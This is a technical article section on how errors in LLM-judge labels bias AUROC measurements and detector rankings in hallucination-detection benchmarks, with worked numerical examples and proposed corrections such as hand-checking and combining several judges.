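In some cells of the CES benchmark, the judge labelled only 4% of the answers as hallucinated. It can't have been flagging 8.5% of correct answers there, because that alone would have pushed the share above 8%. But if it wrongly flagged even 2% of correct answers, about 10 of the 20 answers labelled as hallucinated in a set of 500 would be correct, and the detector's measured advantage over guessing would be half its true size.

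The labels that Fujikawa and Sato collected from two judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5.5, show a similar effect. The judges agreed on 97.7% of a sample of Llama-3.3-70B's TriviaQA answers and 91.0% of a sample of its SQuAD answers. GPT-5 mini labelled only 7% of the TriviaQA answers as hallucinated, compared with 49% on SQuAD. The published rates imply that Claude rejected roughly a quarter of those labels on TriviaQA and a tenth on SQuAD, even though overall agreement was higher on TriviaQA.

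*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC, A(1 − 2p) + p, where A is the true AUROC and p is the chance that any label flips. This is right when half of the answers are hallucinated, because the share of wrong labels is then p both among answers labelled hallucinated and among the rest. When hallucinations are rare, the formula understates the drop in AUROC. If 4% of answers are hallucinated and 5% of the labels flip, it turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.77, but the correct figure is 0.63.

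### When the ranking of detectors survives

Detectors tested on the same outputs with the same labels share the same a and b. If the label errors are independent of every detector's score, all the AUROCs move towards 0.5 by the same factor. Their order then stays the same unless a + b exceeds 1, which means the labels are worse than random.

Even then, the measured differences between detectors get smaller. In the 4% case above, detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77 would be measured at about 0.60 and 0.59, and a small test set could easily put them in the wrong order.

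Random errors preserve the ranking of detectors only on average. In any one set of labels, the errors may favor one detector by chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that a judge's verdict can change with the prompt, the model or the run, yet most studies use a single set of verdicts. They estimate that with one judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC can reach 0.04, or a 95% interval of about ±0.08. Many published differences between detectors are smaller than that.

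In Fujikawa and Sato's experiment, the seven detectors ranked in the same order whether GPT-5 mini or Claude labeled the answers. Claude then used web search to recheck 2,013 of the 3,600 answers, including every one on which the two judges disagreed. After that, the only detectors to swap places were two whose AUROCs differed by 0.001.

The judges' disagreements were probably not entirely random, though. Random errors should lower the best detector's score the most, because that score is the furthest above chance. Instead, the weakest detector, SEP, lost the most (0.024), while the best lost 0.018.

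### Errors that follow length or wording

Rankings can reverse when label errors are related to a detector's score. Suppose a test set has 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, and half of each group are long. The labelling rule penalises length, so it labels 40 of the 50 long correct answers as hallucinated and makes no other mistakes:

| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hallucinated | 90 | 50 |
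| Labelled faithful | 10 | 50 |

One detector has a true AUROC of 0.80, and its scores are unrelated to length. Its measured AUROC is only 0.71 because 40 of the 140 "hallucinated" labels are wrong. Another detector just gives long answers a high score and short ones a low score. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because length is unrelated to whether an answer is hallucinated. But 64% of the answers labelled hallucinated are long, compared with 17% of those labelled faithful, so its measured AUROC is 0.74, higher than the first detector's.

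Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors for this effect, using four question sets, four models with about 7 billion parameters each, and seven ways of labelling answers. They asked the models to answer in one brief sentence. Some detectors depend on answer length by construction. Negative sequence probability, for example, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens and reverses the sign, so each extra token tends to raise the score.

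Baselines that only counted tokens or characters did about as well as real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or sentence-embedding similarity, but they came last when the labels came from a judge. The ranking of negative sequence probability, perplexity and probes also changed greatly with the labelling rule.

Santilli and colleagues tested which labels were better by having four people label each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B. The closest matches to the human labels came from a large Qwen judge and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts. AlignScore's scores did not depend on length, whereas an overlap measure that penalises extra words favoured short answers. The annotators had to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer, so the comparison shows which rule best measures agreement with a reference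 and can't show which best measures truth.

ROUGE-L recall measures how much of the reference appears in the answer, in the right order, so extra words don't lower it. But this means an answer that lists five candidates can pass because one of them is right. If a detector gives such answers high hallucination scores, labeling them faithful makes the detector look less accurate than it is.

Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by choosing the labelling rule that most favours a particular detector. They counted how often each detector ranked in the top three under that rule and when results were averaged over several judges. The detector that scores an answer by its lowest token probability ranked in the top three in 12.5% of experiments with averaged judges and in 50% with the most favourable rule. For a baseline that only counts the tokens in the answer, the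 share rose from 31% to 56%.

They also give a formula for labelling errors that affect particular answers, but it assumes that a mislabelled correct answer has an even chance of scoring higher than a correctly labelled one. In the example above, the chance is 92%, counting ties as half, because the length detector gives the high score to all 40 mislabelled answers but only 10 of the 60 correctly labelled ones. This difference causes the reversal, and the formula leaves it out.

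Other causes are harder to measure than length. Santilli and colleagues suggest that unusual words could both raise a model's uncertainty and reduce an answer's overlap with the reference. An answer's style could also influence a judge, and might affect a detector that asks the model to state its confidence. The risk is greater if the detector and the labelling use the same language model, since its mistakes could then count as correct detections.

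### Two judges in the CES benchmark

Villani and colleagues report a median AUROC for CES of 0.669 on OpenAI's models, using labels from GPT-5.4, and 0.642 on open models, using labels from GPT-4.1-nano.

A fairly ordinary error rate in GPT-4.1-nano's labels could produce the gap. If CES has a true AUROC of 0.669 in both groups and GPT-5.4 makes no mistakes, GPT-4.1-nano's errors would explain the whole gap if a + b were 0.16. With 27% of answers labelled hallucinated, it would need to wrongly flag only 5.6% of correct answers, which is less than GPT-5 mini's 8.5% on TruthfulQA. This calculation does not prove that the judges caused the gap, and their errors could instead be hiding a larger one.

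The statistical evidence for a gap is borderline. A Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher AUROCs, gave a p-value of 0.060, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same AUROCs gave 0.031.

Having both judges label some of the same answers would help to settle the question. Relabelling 50 answers from each of the 80 cells with the other judge, in batches of 20 as before, would take 200 calls. Each group's AUROC could then be calculated with each judge's labels. If the gap appeared with both sets of labels, differences between the judges would be unlikely to explain it, though other differences between the groups, such as sampling temperature, still could.

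Comparisons between detectors within a cell are safer because they use the same judge. P(True) may be an exception for OpenAI's models, since the model evaluates its own answer and another OpenAI model supplies the label. If both tend to accept the same wrong answers, P(True) looks more accurate than it is. Giving the judge the gold answer should reduce this risk but may not remove it.

### How wrong labels move a threshold

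Suppose a user sets a threshold to flag 5% of the calibration outputs labelled faithful, but 10% of those outputs are really hallucinated. The correct threshold would flag 5% of the truly faithful outputs. If half of the mislabelled hallucinations also score above it, it flags 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5% of the outputs labelled faithful. To bring this down to 5%, the user has to raise the threshold, and the detector misses more hallucinations.

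The size of the loss depends on the distribution of the scores. If the scores of faithful and hallucinated outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detection rate falls from 50% to 33% and the true false alarm rate falls from 5% to 1.9%. The promised limit on false alarms still holds, but the threshold is much stricter than the user intended.

The same contamination lowers the detection rate less for a weaker detector. If scores follow bell curves and the true AUROC is 0.65, close to the median for CES, only 14% of hallucinations score above the correct threshold, and contamination lowers this to 12%. Hallucinations that the labels miss also change the threshold little if they are confident errors that score like faithful outputs.

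Wrongly rejecting correct answers can have the opposite effect. If the rejected answers are a random sample of the correct ones, the calibration set shrinks but the threshold stays about the same. If they have unusually high scores, the calibration set makes correct answers look more confident than they are. In the worst case, the 8.5% of correct answers that a judge rejects are the ones with the highest scores. A threshold that flags 5% of the rest would then flag 13% of all correct answers.

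Something similar could happen with GPT-5 mini, to a smaller degree. Fujikawa and Sato say the correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased. Hedged answers may also have higher entropy, but the comparison with human labels did not test this.

Even with the right threshold, label errors can distort the reported detection rate. Suppose a threshold catches 50% of hallucinations and flags 5% of faithful answers. If 4% of the answers are hallucinated and the judge labelling them has GPT-5 mini's error rates, two thirds of the answers labelled hallucinated are faithful. The measured detection rate is then 0.33 × 50% + 0.67 × 5%, or about 20%. Someone who believed this figure might lower the threshold unnecessarily.

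### Checking labels by hand

People can check a random sample of the outputs labelled hallucinated to estimate a, and a sample of those labelled faithful to estimate b. If the errors are independent of the score, the true AUROC is ½ + (measured AUROC − ½)/(1 − a − b).

The correction works well when hallucinations are common. In the 47% case, suppose people check 100 "hallucinated" labels and find 9 wrong. Allowing for sampling error, a is between about 5% and 16%, which puts the corrected AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82. In the 4% case, finding 67 wrong labels out of 100 would put the corrected AUROC between 0.73 and 0.90. Both ranges would be wider in practice because they assume that b is known exactly.

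When hallucinations are rare, it is often better to check every output the judge flags. In the 4% case, the judge flags 122 of 1,000 answers, which a person could check in about two hours at a minute each. This would remove the 82 wrong flags, and the answers labelled faithful would contain less than one hallucination on average. The method would not work with a judge that misses many errors.

A hand-checked sample can also show whether the judge's errors depend on the detector's score. Among answers that people consider correct, those the judge rejected should score about the same as those it accepted. If the rejected answers score higher, the formula can't correct the AUROC. Calculating the AUROC from the human labels alone is safer, although a small sample may include very few hallucinations.

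The sample should come from the task in question. Santilli and colleagues recommend comparing a judge with human annotators before using it on any new task or dataset.

### Using several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose calculating the AUROC separately for each judge's labels and averaging the results. The judges can be different models, the same model with different prompts, or repeated runs. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

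Averaging AUROC across judges makes the result depend less on one judge's random mistakes, but it does not remove the bias towards 0.5. If every judge had GPT-5 mini's error rates and 4% of the answers were wrong, the average would still be about 0.60 for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80.

Combining the verdicts into one label can reduce the bias. If three such judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would wrongly flag about 2% of correct answers instead of 8.5%, and the measured AUROC would be 0.70. Counting an answer as hallucinated only when all three flag it would raise the AUROC to almost 0.80. This stricter rule works here because each judge rarely misses an error, but it would work poorly with judges that often miss them. If the judges all make the same mistakes, for example because they tend to flag hedged answers, neither rule helps.

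For some tasks, a program can replace the judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with tests, and writing tasks with constraints that a program can check. On the writing tasks, most judges ranked the detectors differently from the program. Comparing an answer with a reference text is misleading on these tasks, because two texts can satisfy the same constraints yet have completely different meanings. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, gave a ranking that correlated with the program's. The best detectors varied with the task, so a detector that does well on code or constrained writing may not do well on factual questions.

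### Separating agreed and disputed outputs

Researchers can also report AUROC separately for outputs on which all the judges agree and those on which they disagree. If a detector outperforms the others only on the disputed outputs, its advantage may depend on whose labels are used.

The AUROC on outputs where judges agree is probably higher than a detector would achieve in everyday use, because judges tend to agree on easy cases. They can also agree on the wrong label. Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest using disagreement among judges to find and remove faulty questions. That makes sense when the reference answer is wrong, but removing every disputed output would also remove difficult answers that a detector has to handle in practice.

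Calculating the AUROC twice, once with all the disputed outputs labelled hallucinated and once with all of them labelled faithful, can show how much they matter. A large difference means the result depends heavily on how the disputes are settled. A small difference does not rule this out, because labelling some of the disputed outputs hallucinated and the rest faithful could produce an AUROC outside the range between those two values.
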